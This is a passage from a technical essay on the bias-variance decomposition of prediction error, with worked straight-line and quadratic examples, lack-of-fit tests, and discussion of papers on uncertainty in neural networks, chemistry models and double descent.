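Even a perfect estimate of Var(f̂(x)) would not measure only how little the analyst has learned from a finite sample, because the least-squares variance is proportional to σ². If the noise variance in the running example were 9 instead of 1, the variance at x = 0 would rise from 0.083 to 0.75, with the same twelve inputs and the same straight line. The analyst knows less about the mean in the noisier population, but the aleatoric and estimation terms rise together, so a high variance may reflect scattered outcomes as much as a shortage of cases.

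Low variance does not prove knowledge of the population either. A prediction fixed before training has no variance, as in Geman and colleagues' extreme case, and regularisation lowers variance without adding any information about the population.

### Variance that comes from a wrong model

The variance can also be positive when there is no noise. Let x be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let y equal x. An analyst draws four cases at random and fits a constant by least squares, so the prediction at every x is the average of the four outcomes.

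That average depends on how many of the four inputs are +1. It is 0 if two are, 0.5 if three are and 1 if all four are. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 0.25. At x = 1, the noise variance is 0, the variance of the prediction is 0.25 and the squared bias is 1, for a total of 1.25. If the analyst had fixed the inputs at two of each value, the constant would always be 0 and so would the variance of the prediction. That variance would also be 0 if the analyst fitted a straight line, as long as the sample contained both values of x.

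Buja and colleagues use the law of total variance to split the variance of the fitted coefficients into two parts, conditioning on the inputs drawn. The first part, the average variance given the inputs, is due to noise. The second is the variance, across draws of the inputs, of the best fit to the true means at those inputs. It is zero if the model is right, and otherwise comes from what they call a "conspiracy" between nonlinearity and random inputs. In large samples the two parts take the same form, with the noise variance σ²(x) in the first and η(x)² in the second, where η(x) is the gap between the true mean μ(x) and the best model in the class. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the result from linear regression to other kinds of regression.

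The same effect explains why random inputs would raise the variance in the running example. The best straight line misses the true means by 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3, so η² averages 2/9. If the three inputs are equally likely and n is large, the variance at x = 0 is about (1 + 2/9)/n instead of 1/n, an increase of 22%. This extra variance is estimation uncertainty by definition, and more data would shrink it. But fitting a curve, which is supposed to be the remedy for model-bias uncertainty, would remove it completely.

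### Repeated answers from one trained model

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same trained model can answer the same question differently each time. The variance of those answers is easy to measure because no retraining is needed. It is not the variance over training sets, because the training set and the weights stay fixed.

*The Hot Mess of AI* applies bias and variance to AI errors, but it averages over the randomness in a fixed model's output rather than over training sets, and it notes this difference from the classical usage. In most experiments, it uses at least 30 answers per question. On two multiple-choice tests, it also varies the worked examples that precede the question. The paper assumes that the noise is zero, and it finds that variance makes up a larger share of the error on questions where models reason for longer.

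Their "bias" is therefore the distance between the truth and one trained model's average answer, which includes any error that another training run would not have repeated. Suppose that, under squared error, answers vary around each trained model's own average with a variance of 0.09, those averages vary between training runs with a variance of 0.04, and their overall mean is 0.1 from the truth. Over training runs and answers together, the variance is 0.13 and the squared bias is 0.01, so variance accounts for about 93% of the error. Studying only one trained model gives a variance of 0.09 and a squared "bias" that averages 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, so variance appears to account for only about 64%.

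The narrower average suits the paper's question of whether a given model fails the same way each time. On a set of difficult science questions, averaging up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. Under the paper's definition, that bias includes any variance that a new training run would have revealed.

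## Measuring the bias and saying where it comes from

The squared bias, (f̄(x) − μ(x))², is the hardest of the three terms to estimate, because it requires the true mean as well as an average over training sets. It also corresponds least closely to a type of uncertainty, because a model can be biased even when its class is correct, and a wrong class doesn't produce bias at every input.

### Two sources of bias

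Let h(x) be the best model in the class, meaning the one with the lowest expected squared error over the population. The bias at x is then the sum of two gaps:

f̄(x) − μ(x) = [h(x) − μ(x)] + [f̄(x) − h(x)]

The first gap depends only on the class and the population, while the second depends on how the analyst fits the model. In the straight-line example, the second gap is zero.

Suppose the analyst adds a penalty that halves the fitted slope, as ridge regression does here if the penalty is 8 times the squared slope. The average line becomes 2/3 + x/2.

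| x | Best line minus truth | Average fitted line minus best line | Bias | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.333 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.028 |
| 0 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| 1 | −0.333 | −0.5 | −0.833 | 0.694 |
| Average of squares | 0.222 | 0.167 | | 0.389 |

Averaged over the three inputs, the squares of the two gaps add up to the squared bias, 0.222 + 0.167 = 0.389, because the products of the gaps, −0.167, 0 and 0.167, sum to zero. The products average to zero in any population, since the errors of a best-fitting line are uncorrelated with every straight line. At a single input, the squares need not add up to the squared bias. At x = −1 they are 0.111 and 0.25, but the squared bias is only 0.028, because the penalty happens to move the prediction towards the truth.

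*Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024) gives the general version, in which the average squared bias is the sum of the approximation error and the estimation bias. The approximation error is how much the best model's expected error exceeds that of μ. The estimation bias is how much the average fitted model's expected error exceeds the best model's. The paper cites a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman for the linear case, where the two parts are called "model bias" and "estimation bias".

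Brown and Ali add that ordinary least squares has no estimation bias, so its squared bias is all approximation error. This is exact when the inputs are fixed or the model is correct, but least squares can have estimation bias when the inputs are random and the model is wrong. Suppose μ(x) = x², the inputs 1 and 2 are equally common, and an analyst fits a line through the origin to a single noiseless case. The fitted slope is 1 or 2, which averages 1.5, while the best slope for the population is 1.8.

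### Why bias/variance is not approximation/estimation

Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced the approximation–estimation decomposition in the 1970s, in the work that founded statistical learning theory. It divides a single fitted model's expected error above that of μ into two parts. The approximation error is the expected error of the best model in its class above that of μ, and the estimation error is the fitted model's expected error above that of the best model. Brown and Ali found many texts that treat this as the bias-variance decomposition under other names, equating approximation error with bias and estimation error with variance.

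The line with the halved slope shows the difference. Its variance averages 0.104, so its expected error above the noise is 0.493. The bias-variance split of that figure is 0.389 + 0.104, and the approximation–estimation split is 0.222 + 0.271. The estimation bias of 0.167 belongs to the bias in one split and to the estimation error in the other. (Brown and Ali also separate out an "optimisation error" for models that don't reach the lowest training error. The 0.271 includes it.)

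Estimation bias can also be negative, because the average of many models from a class may not belong to the class. Brown and Ali's example is the regression stump, a model that cuts the inputs at one point and predicts one number on each side. Suppose the inputs 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, the true means are 0, 1 and 2, and there is no noise. The best stumps predict either 0, 1.5, 1.5 or 0.5, 0.5, 2, and both have an average squared error of 0.167. In a large training set, least squares picks the first if there are more cases at 1 than at 3, and the second if there are fewer. Half of all training sets lead to each, so the average prediction is 0.25, 1, 1.75. No stump can make these predictions, because it has only two values to give, and their average squared error is only 0.042.

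The approximation error is therefore 0.167, the estimation bias −0.125 and the squared bias 0.042. The variance is 0.125. It doesn't shrink as the training set grows, because it is always random which end of the range has more cases. An analyst who mistook this variance for estimation uncertainty would collect more data, which wouldn't reduce it. A tree with two cuts would fit the means exactly.

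Brown and Ali found the same thing in a simulation with regression trees, where the bias fell to zero once the trees were more than six levels deep but the approximation error stayed above zero. An analyst who saw only the bias would have wrongly concluded that the trees could represent the true function. Nearest-neighbour regression behaved similarly. Model classes that contain every average of their members, such as straight lines, cannot have negative estimation bias under squared error.

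### A correct model with bias and a wrong model without it

An analyst estimates a mean from four observations with noise variance 1, using a constant model, which is correct. The sample mean has no bias and a variance of 1/4, so its expected squared distance from the true mean is 0.25. If the true mean is 1 and the analyst instead reports 0.8 times the sample mean, the squared bias is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16, so the expected squared distance falls to 0.20.

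The class of models is correctly specified here, so a squared bias of 0.04 can't measure uncertainty about the class. A richer model wouldn't remove the bias, but more data would, provided the analyst shrinks less as the sample grows. With forty observations, the best multiplier is 0.976 and the squared bias is 0.0006.

The amount of bias also depends on the unknown mean. If the true mean were 3, multiplying the sample mean by 0.8 would produce a squared bias of 0.36 and a total error of 0.52, about twice the error of the sample mean itself. The analyst can't tell from the formula which case applies, and would need at least a prior over the mean to calculate an average error.

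Conversely, a bias of zero at one input is no evidence that the model has the right form. In the straight-line example, the average line 2/3 + x crosses the true curve x + x² where x² = 2/3, at x = ±0.816, so the squared bias is zero at those two inputs even though no straight line is correct. The crossing points depend on where the training cases lie. With 80% of them at x = 0, the average line was 0.2 + x, which crosses the curve at x = ±0.447.

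### Bias that every member of an ensemble shares

Adding the same number to every prediction leaves the variance unchanged, so if an ensemble's predictions are all 0.667 too high, their spread is the same as if they were right on average. With a million observations at each input, straight lines fitted to different training sets would all predict about 0.667 at x = 0, where the true mean is 0.

Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, prove a general result of this kind for neural networks that forecast wind power. As the training set grows, the plausible parameter values converge to a single value, so the disagreement among plausible models goes to zero. They state the result for a correctly specified model, but add in parentheses that the limit may be the best-fitting parameter in the class, in which case the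 disagreement vanishes even though the model is wrong. They then equate the remaining predicted variance with the true noise, which is correct only if the class contains the true model. For a straight line with a flexible variance output, the remaining variance at x = 0 would be 1.444, but the true noise variance is 1.

Disagreement may still be a useful warning if it tends to be high where the bias is high. *On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models* reports that, across examples, the variance of a network's prediction is roughly proportional to its squared bias, with more scatter where the bias is larger. The paper measures bias as the distance from an example's recorded label, so it includes label noise. The pattern is empirical, and other models needn't follow it. The straight line, for example, has its lowest variance, 0.083, at x = 0, where its squared bias is highest.

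An ensemble can reveal a bias that only some of its members have. If an analyst fits quadratic curves as well as straight lines, the two groups' predictions at x = 0 differ by 0.667 on average. This comparison is not possible when the members differ only in their random seeds or training cases.

### The dispute over flexible models

Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) accept in *JUCAL*, a paper on adjusting classifiers' uncertainty estimates, that an ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty includes approximation error when its models come from too narrow a class. They use the universal approximation theorem to argue that this inconsistency "vanishes" when the models are expressive enough. Under that theorem, a sufficiently large neural network can approximate essentially any function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired.

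Jiménez and colleagues agree that approximation error vanishes for such networks, but they say that estimation bias remains because learning from a finite training set requires regularisation. They say regularisation is why the networks in their simulation missed the oscillations. Heiss and colleagues in effect concede the point elsewhere in the same paper, where they say that over-regularised ensembles usually overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

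The theorem guarantees that a good network exists, but training may fail to find it. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, list possible reasons: explicit penalties, stopping the training early, a limited computing budget, and the usual training algorithm's tendency to leave some of a network's capacity unused. They expect the resulting bias to be worse when data are scarce. Schmid, Fernandes del Pozo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Uncertainty Quantification in Universal Differential Equations*, likewise write that networks are unbiased in the limit but usually biased with small or medium amounts of data. They nevertheless assume zero bias in their own work, which combines networks with differential equations, and acknowledge that they can't guarantee it.

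A moving average makes the disagreement concrete. It predicts the mean outcome of all training cases within a distance w of x, and with a small enough w it can follow any smooth curve. For μ(x) = x + x² and evenly spaced inputs, its bias away from the ends of the range is w²/3. If there are d cases per unit of x and the noise variance is 1, its variance is 1/(2wd). The expected squared error is lowest when

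w⁴/9 = ¼ × 1/(2wd)

so at the best width the squared bias is a quarter of the variance, whatever the size of the training set. With 1,000 cases between −1 and 1, the best width is about 0.30, the squared bias is 0.0008 and the variance is 0.0034. With 100,000 cases, both are about forty times smaller. The bias does vanish in the limit, as Heiss and colleagues would expect, but it never stops being a fifth of the error above the noise.

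*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* measured bias and variance on four classification and regression tasks and found that both can fall as the number of network parameters grows. This supports using flexible models but doesn't show that the remaining bias is negligible for any particular data set.

Gruber and colleagues object that even a universal approximator needs every relevant feature, but their target is the mean given the full set of features. When the target is instead the mean given the recorded features, Heiss and colleagues are right about approximation error in the limit. But an analyst with a finite data set still has to check for bias.

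### Testing for lack of fit

Jiménez and colleagues recommend assessing bias separately, through held-out validation or subject expertise. Validation error includes noise, but repeated outcomes at the same input can help separate it out.

For the twelve outcomes in the straight-line example, the squared residuals sum to 11.667, of which 8.14 is pure error. The remaining 3.527 comes from the distances between the three averages and the line. The line has two coefficients, so these distances have one degree of freedom, while pure error has nine. Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom gives mean squares of 3.527 and 0.904.

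If the line were right, both mean squares would have an expectation of 1, the noise variance. Because the line is wrong, the first has an expectation of 1 + 4 × (1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9) = 3.667. The lack-of-fit test takes the ratio of the two mean squares, here 3.90, and rejects the line if the ratio is too large to be plausibly due to chance. With normal noise, the usual 5% threshold for these degrees of freedom is 5.12, so the test does not reject the line. It would reject the line for only about three in ten training sets of this size. With forty observations at each input instead of four, the first mean square would have an expectation of 27.7 and the test would almost always reject the line.

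The same figures give an estimate of the average squared bias at the training inputs. The difference between the two mean squares, divided by the number of cases, is (3.527 − 0.904)/12 = 0.219. The true value is 0.222, but the closeness is luck, because the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.30 across training sets.

The test assumes that the repeats are independent cases and that the noise variance is the same at every input. It can mislead in several ways:

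- A failure to reject may only mean that the data set is small.
- In a very large data set, a rejection may reflect a trivial bias. With a million observations at each input, the test would almost always reject a line whose average squared bias was 0.00002.
- It gives no information about other inputs. At x = 2 the squared bias of the average line was 11.1.
- A quadratic curve passes through all three averages, which leaves no degrees of freedom to test it.
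- It concerns the class and not the fitted model. If the analyst halved the slope afterwards, the average squared bias would rise by 0.167 and the test result would stay the same.

### Subtracting the noise and the variance

Since the three terms add up to the expected squared error, an analyst who knows the total and two of the terms can find the third. In the straight-line example, subtracting the noise variance and the average variance of the fitted prediction from the average error on new outcomes leaves the average squared bias:

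1.389 − 1 − 0.167 = 0.222

Gruber and colleagues note that James and later researchers have attempted something similar for 0-1 loss, starting with an approximation of the noise.

The squared bias is hard to estimate because it is a small difference between large numbers. If prediction errors are roughly normal, the squared error of one test case has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.389 = 1.96. Estimating the squared bias with a standard error of 0.074, a third of its size, therefore takes (1.96/0.074)², or about 700 test cases. This assumes that the analyst knows the noise variance and the variance of the prediction exactly. An estimate of the noise variance from pure error with nine degrees of freedom has a standard deviation of 0.47, about twice the squared bias.

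The test error must also be averaged over retrained models. With one fitted line and unlimited test data, the error converges to the noise plus that line's squared distance from the truth. If the line were 2/3 + x, the test error would be 1.222, and subtracting the noise and the variance would leave only 0.056. Across training sets, the expected test error of a single line has a standard deviation of 0.167, which more test cases can't reduce. Averaging the errors of lines from five independent training sets would reduce the standard deviation to 0.075.

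A noise estimate that depends on the model causes a worse problem, because the squared bias is already in it.

| Noise estimate, for the straight line | Expected value | What subtraction leaves for squared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pure error | 1 | 0.222 |
| Residual variance | 1.267 | −0.044 |
| Best variance output, averaged over training sets | 1.389 | −0.167 |

An analyst who takes the noise from a network's variance output and finds no bias has therefore learned nothing about the bias. Underestimating the variance, by contrast, makes the estimate of squared bias too high. On the taxi data, subtracting the deep ensemble's 0.0083 instead of the full 0.0129 would leave 0.0046 of variance in that estimate.

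### A richer model or a simulated truth

Comparing the model with a more flexible one doesn't require a noise estimate, because noise in the test outcomes adds the same amount to both models' expected errors. In the example, a quadratic curve has no bias and an average variance of 3/12 = 0.25, so its expected error on new outcomes is 1.25, compared with 1.389 for the line. The improvement of 0.139 is smaller than the line's squared bias of 0.222 because the extra coefficient adds 0.083 of variance.

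With too little data, the comparison can favor the wrong model. If the analyst had only one observation at each input, the expected errors would be 1.889 for the line and 2 for the quadratic, so the quadratic would look worse even though it is the correct model. The comparison also assumes that the richer model is nearly unbiased. If both models miss the same feature of the curve, they will have similar errors, and the analyst may take this as evidence that neither is biased.

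In a simulation, the analyst chooses μ and can compare it directly with the average prediction over many training sets. With R training sets, the squared difference overestimates the squared bias by the variance divided by R, on average. At x = 0 in the example, this excess is 0.083/20 = 0.004 for twenty sets. Simulation can also measure estimation bias, which the lack-of-fit test can't.

The bias found by simulation depends on which model is treated as the truth. If the analyst who fits a straight line simulates from the line fitted to the twelve outcomes, a straight line is correct in every simulated data set and the bias is zero. If the analyst simulates from a quadratic fitted to the same outcomes, the average squared bias is 0.294. The true value is 0.222. Over training sets, the quadratic gives 0.306 on average, which is too high because the quadratic follows the noise in the three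 averages as well as the curve in μ.

### A second model that predicts the error

Lahlou and colleagues propose Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP), which trains a second model to predict the first model's loss at x, using cases the first model wasn't trained on. Subtracting a noise estimate from the predicted loss gives an estimate of the "excess risk", which under squared error is (f̂(x) − μ(x))². Without a noise estimate, the predicted loss serves as an upper bound on the excess risk.

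The analyst who predicts 0.567 at x = 0 has an expected loss of 1.321 there, of which 0.321 is excess risk. The excess risk includes the effect of the wrong model, which disagreement among straight lines would not reflect. It describes the one model the analyst will use, not an average over training sets, so it differs from the squared bias, which is 0.444. It also doesn't show how much of the error a better model class would remove.

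The second model's target is the same as the best variance output of a two-output network, but DEUP subtracts a noise estimate from it and treats the remainder as epistemic, instead of treating the whole value as aleatoric. The result therefore depends heavily on the noise estimate. An analyst who took that estimate from a well-trained variance output would be subtracting the target from itself and would find no epistemic uncertainty anywhere.

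Lahlou and colleagues illustrate the method with a Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. They fitted it to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2. In the gap, the model's standard deviation was far too small to cover the true function. After they added five points and refitted, the standard deviation fell to almost zero everywhere, with nothing to indicate how wrong the first fit had been. An error predictor trained on the first model's actual errors gave more reasonable estimates.

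Lahlou and colleagues designed DEUP mainly for systems that choose their own next training cases. Such a system can measure the current model's error on each new case before adding the case to the training set. Retraining on that case usually reduces the model's error there, so the recorded error becomes out of date. To allow for this, they give the second model extra inputs, mainly the density of training cases near x and the first model's variance estimate.

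Jiménez and colleagues say that methods that predict the loss are robust to model bias but require training and maintaining a second model. These methods are robust only to the extent that the second model is accurate. That model can also be biased, and it learns from individual squared errors, which are very noisy.

The method also assumes that future cases resemble the held-out ones. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) applies DEUP to a model that ranks shares, with a second model trained on the ranking errors from earlier periods. The paper points out that this second model estimates the average loss over the mixture of market regimes in its training data. If the expected loss at some x is 1 in calm markets and 3 in turbulent ones, and the two are equally common, the best error predictor that uses only x gives 2 in both. If markets became turbulent and stayed that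 way, the prediction would remain at 2 until the analyst retrained the second model on new errors.

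## Deciding whether more data, a richer model or better features will help

An analyst who knows which term is large can choose an action that reduces it, but most actions change more than one term. The table gives the usual effects when new cases come from the same population as the training cases.

| Action | Noise variance | Variance of f̂(x) | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cases | unchanged | falls | approximation error stays, estimation bias usually falls |
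| Averaging repeated measurements of each training outcome | unchanged for a single new outcome | falls | unchanged |
| A new, relevant feature | falls | can rise or fall | can rise or fall |
| A larger model class | unchanged | usually rises, but can fall in large networks | usually falls |
| Stronger regularisation | unchanged | falls | usually rises |
| Averaging models that differ only in their seeds | unchanged | procedural part falls | unchanged |

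### More cases, repeated measurements and new features

In the straight-line example with m observations at each input, the line's average error above the noise is 2/(3m) + 2/9. Going from four observations per input to sixteen lowers it from 0.389 to 0.264, but no number of observations will bring it below 0.222.

More data can even make a wrong model worse. Suppose the analyst has four observations at each input and quadruples the data set by adding 36 more, all at x = 0. The average line moves down from 2/3 + x to 1/6 + x because most of the data are now at x = 0. If the three inputs are equally common among new cases, the error above the noise rises from 0.389 to 0.576. The same 36 observations would reduce a quadratic's error from 0.25 to 0.175. *Uncertainty Calibration in Molecular Machine Learning* reports a similar concern in chemistry, where larger data sets may reduce reliability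 if they represent the relevant molecules poorly.

Measuring the same training cases again reduces only measurement noise. In the earlier example, Y = X + Z + ε, the unrecorded Z differs between patients and ε has variance 1. If ε is measurement error, averaging k readings per patient lowers the noise variance in the training outcomes from 2 to 1 + 1/k. A total of N readings covers N/k patients, and the variance of their average at a given x is (1 + k)/N. This is lowest at k = 1, so it is better to measure two patients once than the same one twice, unless new patients cost more to recruit.

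Repeating an input measurement changes x itself, so it can lower the noise variance. In the blood-pressure example, averaging four independent cuff readings instead of using one would lower the noise variance from 1.5 to 1.2.

A new feature also lowers the noise variance, but the model has to estimate its effect. Suppose the outcome contains bZ, where Z is ±1 and the remaining noise has variance 1. Leaving Z out adds b² to the noise variance, and including it adds about 1/n to the average variance of the prediction. With 100 cases, the feature improves predictions only if |b| is larger than about 0.1. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) describes the same effect for irrelevant features, whose estimated coefficients add to the test error.

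### The line or the quadratic

The quadratic has no bias, and its average variance is 1/m. The table compares it with the line and with an equally weighted average of the two models' predictions.

| Observations per input | Line | Quadratic | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.889 | 1.000 | 0.806 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.500 | 0.431 |
| 4 | 0.389 | 0.250 | 0.243 |
| 10 | 0.289 | 0.100 | 0.131 |

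The line and the quadratic would tie at m = 1.5. With one observation per input, the line predicts better despite its bias. The model with more "model uncertainty" can therefore have the lower error, and an analyst who tried to minimise model uncertainty would choose the worse model. The review *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* likewise notes that linear regression can be a useful choice when data are scarce.

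The tie depends on the noise and the curvature. If the true mean is x + cx² and the noise variance is σ², the line's squared bias averages 2c²/9 and the quadratic's extra variance is σ²/(3m). The quadratic has the lower error when

c² > 1.5σ²/m

The right-hand side is the variance of the fitted value of c, so the richer model predicts better when the true coefficient is larger than the standard error of its estimate. If the noise variance were 4 instead of 1, the two models would predict equally well at six observations per input.

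The analyst doesn't know c, but the lack-of-fit ratio gives some evidence about it. At the value of c where the two models tie, the expected mean square for lack of fit is 2σ², so a ratio above about 2 favours the quadratic. The twelve outcomes gave a ratio of 3.90, which is too low to reject the line but high enough to suggest that the quadratic will predict better. The Akaike information criterion, which Gruber and colleagues present as a way to choose among models that may all be wrong, adds a penalty of 2 for each extra coefficient, which gives the same threshold in large samples.

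The average of the two models predicts better than either at one, two and four observations per input. It has half the line's bias, so a quarter of its squared bias, and only a little more variance than the line. Averaging is a form of regularisation, because it gives the quadratic fit with its curved part halved. With m observations per input, the best multiplier for the curved part is m/(m + 1.5), which is 0.4 for one observation and 0.73 for four. For ten it is 0.87, so halving the curved part shrinks it too much, as the last row of the table shows.

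### Controlled experiments on molecules

In *Characterizing Uncertainty in Machine Learning for Chemistry*, Heid, McGill and colleagues (2023) tested several of these actions on data whose noise they controlled. They calculated an artificial enthalpy (a measure of heat content) for 7.9 million small molecules by adding up fixed contributions from each atom and its immediate surroundings. The outcomes had no noise beyond rounding, and the atoms and bonds in the network's input determined them completely.

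They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 kcal/mol to the training outcomes. When they tested the networks on clean outcomes, the error kept falling as the training set grew. On noisy outcomes, the same networks' root-mean-square error levelled off at 1 kcal/mol, so the noise in the test outcomes hid their continued improvement. Noise with other distributions but the same mean and standard deviation gave nearly the same curves.

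By the decomposition, a network whose predictions are typically 0.3 away from the true means has an observed error of √(1 + 0.3²) = 1.044. If its predictions are typically 0.1 away, the observed error is 1.005. Cutting the distance from the true means to a third therefore lowers the observed error by less than 4%.

Sorkun, Koelman and Er (2020), in *Pushing the limits of solubility prediction via quality-oriented data selection*, distinguished "actual" from "observed" performance. Kolmar and Grulke added artificial noise to chemical data and, according to *Improved Machine Learning Predictions of EC50s Using Uncertainty Estimation from Dose–Response Data*, found that models can be more accurate than the data they were trained on.

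Noisy test labels make such an improvement look small, but it can still be detected. If the noise is random, it cancels on average when the analyst compares the two networks' squared errors case by case. For independent, normal errors of the sizes above, the difference in squared error averages 0.08 per case, with a standard deviation of about 0.65. Around 600 test cases would put the average difference three standard errors above zero. The comparison fails if the test labels share a systematic error, such as one from a laboratory's miscalibrated instrument.

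Heid and colleagues also divided the error on noise-free data into "bias" and "variance". Variance made up roughly 5–10% of the error with the smallest training sets and 60–80% with the largest, because the bias fell faster than the variance as data was added. Increasing the layer width from 50 to 2,000 units reduced the bias by about a factor of two and, at intermediate training-set sizes, the variance by about a factor of ten.

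These terms differ slightly from those in the identity. Each ensemble had five networks trained on the same data from different starting weights, so "variance" covers only procedural variance. "Bias" is the error that would remain if a very large ensemble were trained on that one training set, so it includes data variance. The shares also refer to absolute error, which doesn't split in the same way as squared error. The falling bias therefore doesn't show that more data corrects a wrong model class. The finding does support the narrower advice that averaging networks helps little when data are scarce and a lot when they are plentiful.

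Changes to the features and the architecture helped where more data did not. On a set of quantum-mechanical calculations, adding the size of the rings in each molecule to the network's input lowered the mean absolute error from 0.30 to 0.19 eV with 100,000 molecules. In another test, Heid and colleagues compared networks that summed their descriptions of the individual atoms with networks that averaged them. Averaging discards the number of atoms, which matters because enthalpy grows with the size of the molecule. Both performed acceptably when the training and test molecules all had seven to nine atoms. On molecules with one to six atoms, the averaging network did not improve as its training set grew.

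More data can help a model recover some missing information. When Heid and colleagues labelled nitrogen atoms as carbon, a network with a large enough training set could infer some of what was lost from the rest of the molecule's structure. When they summarised each molecule in only ten numbers, no amount of data could make up for the lost information.

### When a plateau looks like noise

With real data, an analyst can see that the error has stopped falling but not why. Attia, Burns and colleagues met this problem when predicting the solubility of new compounds in organic solvents (*Data-driven organic solubility prediction at the limit of aleatoric uncertainty*, 2025). They trained two very different kinds of network, and both reached a root-mean-square error of 0.83 in log₁₀ solubility on one test set. The error stopped improving after about 500 experiments' worth of training data. When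 more than one source reported the same solution, the laboratories' values differed by 0.75 on the same measure. Attia and colleagues conclude that the models are close to the limit set by the test data, and that the field needs better test data more than larger training sets.

That limit may be lower than 0.75. If 0.75 is the typical difference between two laboratories' values, it includes the noise in both, and a single value has a noise standard deviation of 0.75/√2 = 0.53. The models' own error would then be √(0.83² − 0.53²) = 0.64, instead of the 0.36 obtained with 0.75. The 0.75 estimate also comes from only 34 solutions of eight compounds.

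Attia and colleagues' other evidence is that the two models' predictions correlate more with each other (0.81) than with the test outcomes (about 0.65). Noise in the test outcomes would produce this pattern, but so would a bias that both models share, or chance patterns in the training set used for both.

*Blinded Predictions and Post Hoc Analysis of the Second Solubility Challenge Data* recounts that many solubility researchers attributed the limit on predicting solubility in water to experimental error of about 0.6. The first solubility challenge then tested models on data with a reported error near 0.05, later revised to about four times that. The best models still had errors of 0.7 to 1.1, so in that case the models limited accuracy, not the labels. *Physics-Based Solubility Prediction for Organic Molecules* concludes that it is still unclear how much of the observed error comes from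 experiments and how much from models.

Klamt, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction*, found a similar plateau when predicting the activity of drugs that make cells break down a chosen protein. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen active compound above an inactive one. Published models score 0.85 to 0.91 when the test proteins also appear in training, but across eight architectures performance levelled off near 0.67 on new proteins. Klamt and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences between laboratories. However, retraining with five examples from each new protein and some extra chemical features raised the score from 0.668 to 0.705, so noise alone does not explain the plateau, even though changing the architecture had not helped.

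Their search for better settings shows the risk of choosing a remedy by its best score. The top-scoring configuration of 2,000 reached 0.764 in a single run but averaged 0.603 over five seeds, about the drop one would expect from picking the luckiest of 2,000 noisy results.

The cleanest way to test whether label quality limits performance is to get better labels for the test set alone. *MOLAR* (2026) does this with drug-screening data, training on quick single-dose results and testing on more reliable follow-up dose-response measurements.

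### Why a larger network can vary less

*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* reports that, in networks with one hidden layer, total variance fell with width even with only 100 training images. Beyond a certain width, the data variance rose slowly and levelled off while the procedural variance kept falling. Geman and colleagues had claimed in 1992 that variance rises with the number of hidden units, but the paper points out that their own experiments did not clearly support this.

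In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers of increasing width on separate halves of the CIFAR-10 data. As width increased, the bias fell steadily, while the variance rose to a peak and then fell. The total error declined throughout because the bias was much larger than the variance. When they added wrong labels to the training data, the variance peak became large enough to show in the total error, which fell, rose and fell again. Greater depth, by contrast, lowered the bias but raised the variance.

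Double descent is the fall, rise and second fall of test error as a model grows. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model can fit every training outcome exactly.

Linear regression shows why there is a peak. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the variance in a standard large-sample model as σ²γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the number of features divided by the number of cases. The variance rises from σ² at γ = 0.5 to 9σ² at γ = 0.9. Near the threshold at γ = 1, only one set of coefficients fits the data, and those coefficients may have to be huge to fit the noise.

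Beyond the threshold, many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly, and the variance depends on which set the training method finds. Suppose there is one training case with p features, each +1 or −1 at random. The exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients spreads the outcome evenly over all p features. At a new input, about half the features have the opposite sign from the training case, so the contributions of all the features mostly cancel, and the noise in the training outcome adds only σ²/p to the variance on average. With 100 features, that is 0.01σ², even though the model fits the noisy training outcome exactly.

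In this example, the variance is low, but the predictions at new inputs also shrink towards zero, whatever the true mean is. Extra width improves a network's predictions only if the additional units also help it represent the true function.

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, studied the peak in a network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. They found that the part of the variance that explodes comes from the interaction between the training data and the starting weights, not from either alone. For instance, suppose two seeds give predictions of 0 and 2 with one training set, and 2 and 0 with another. Averaging over seeds gives 1 for each training set, and averaging over training sets gives 1 for each seed, but the variance of the four predictions is 1. In their model, averaging over either source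 removes the peak. Noise in the training labels makes the peak higher but is not necessary for it.

### Double descent in recent work

Recent papers treat double descent as less mysterious and less common than it once seemed. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent to about three decades before its rediscovery in 2019 and notes that it also occurs in linear models and random forests. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) says double descent is no longer expected with early stopping and generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. *From Approximation to Emergence* says double descent is consistent with the bias-variance decomposition and does not mean that larger models are always better.

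Experiments from 2026 also show that the curve depends on the setup. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) found a peak for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 but none for simpler networks on handwritten digits, where accuracy rose from 89.7% with 8 hidden units to 96.7% with 128. *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026) reports a second rise in error for very wide networks, but the rise disappeared after retraining with a different learning rate and 4,000 passes through the data. An analyst has to measure the variance by retraining at the sizes under consideration, because it can't be inferred from the number of parameters.

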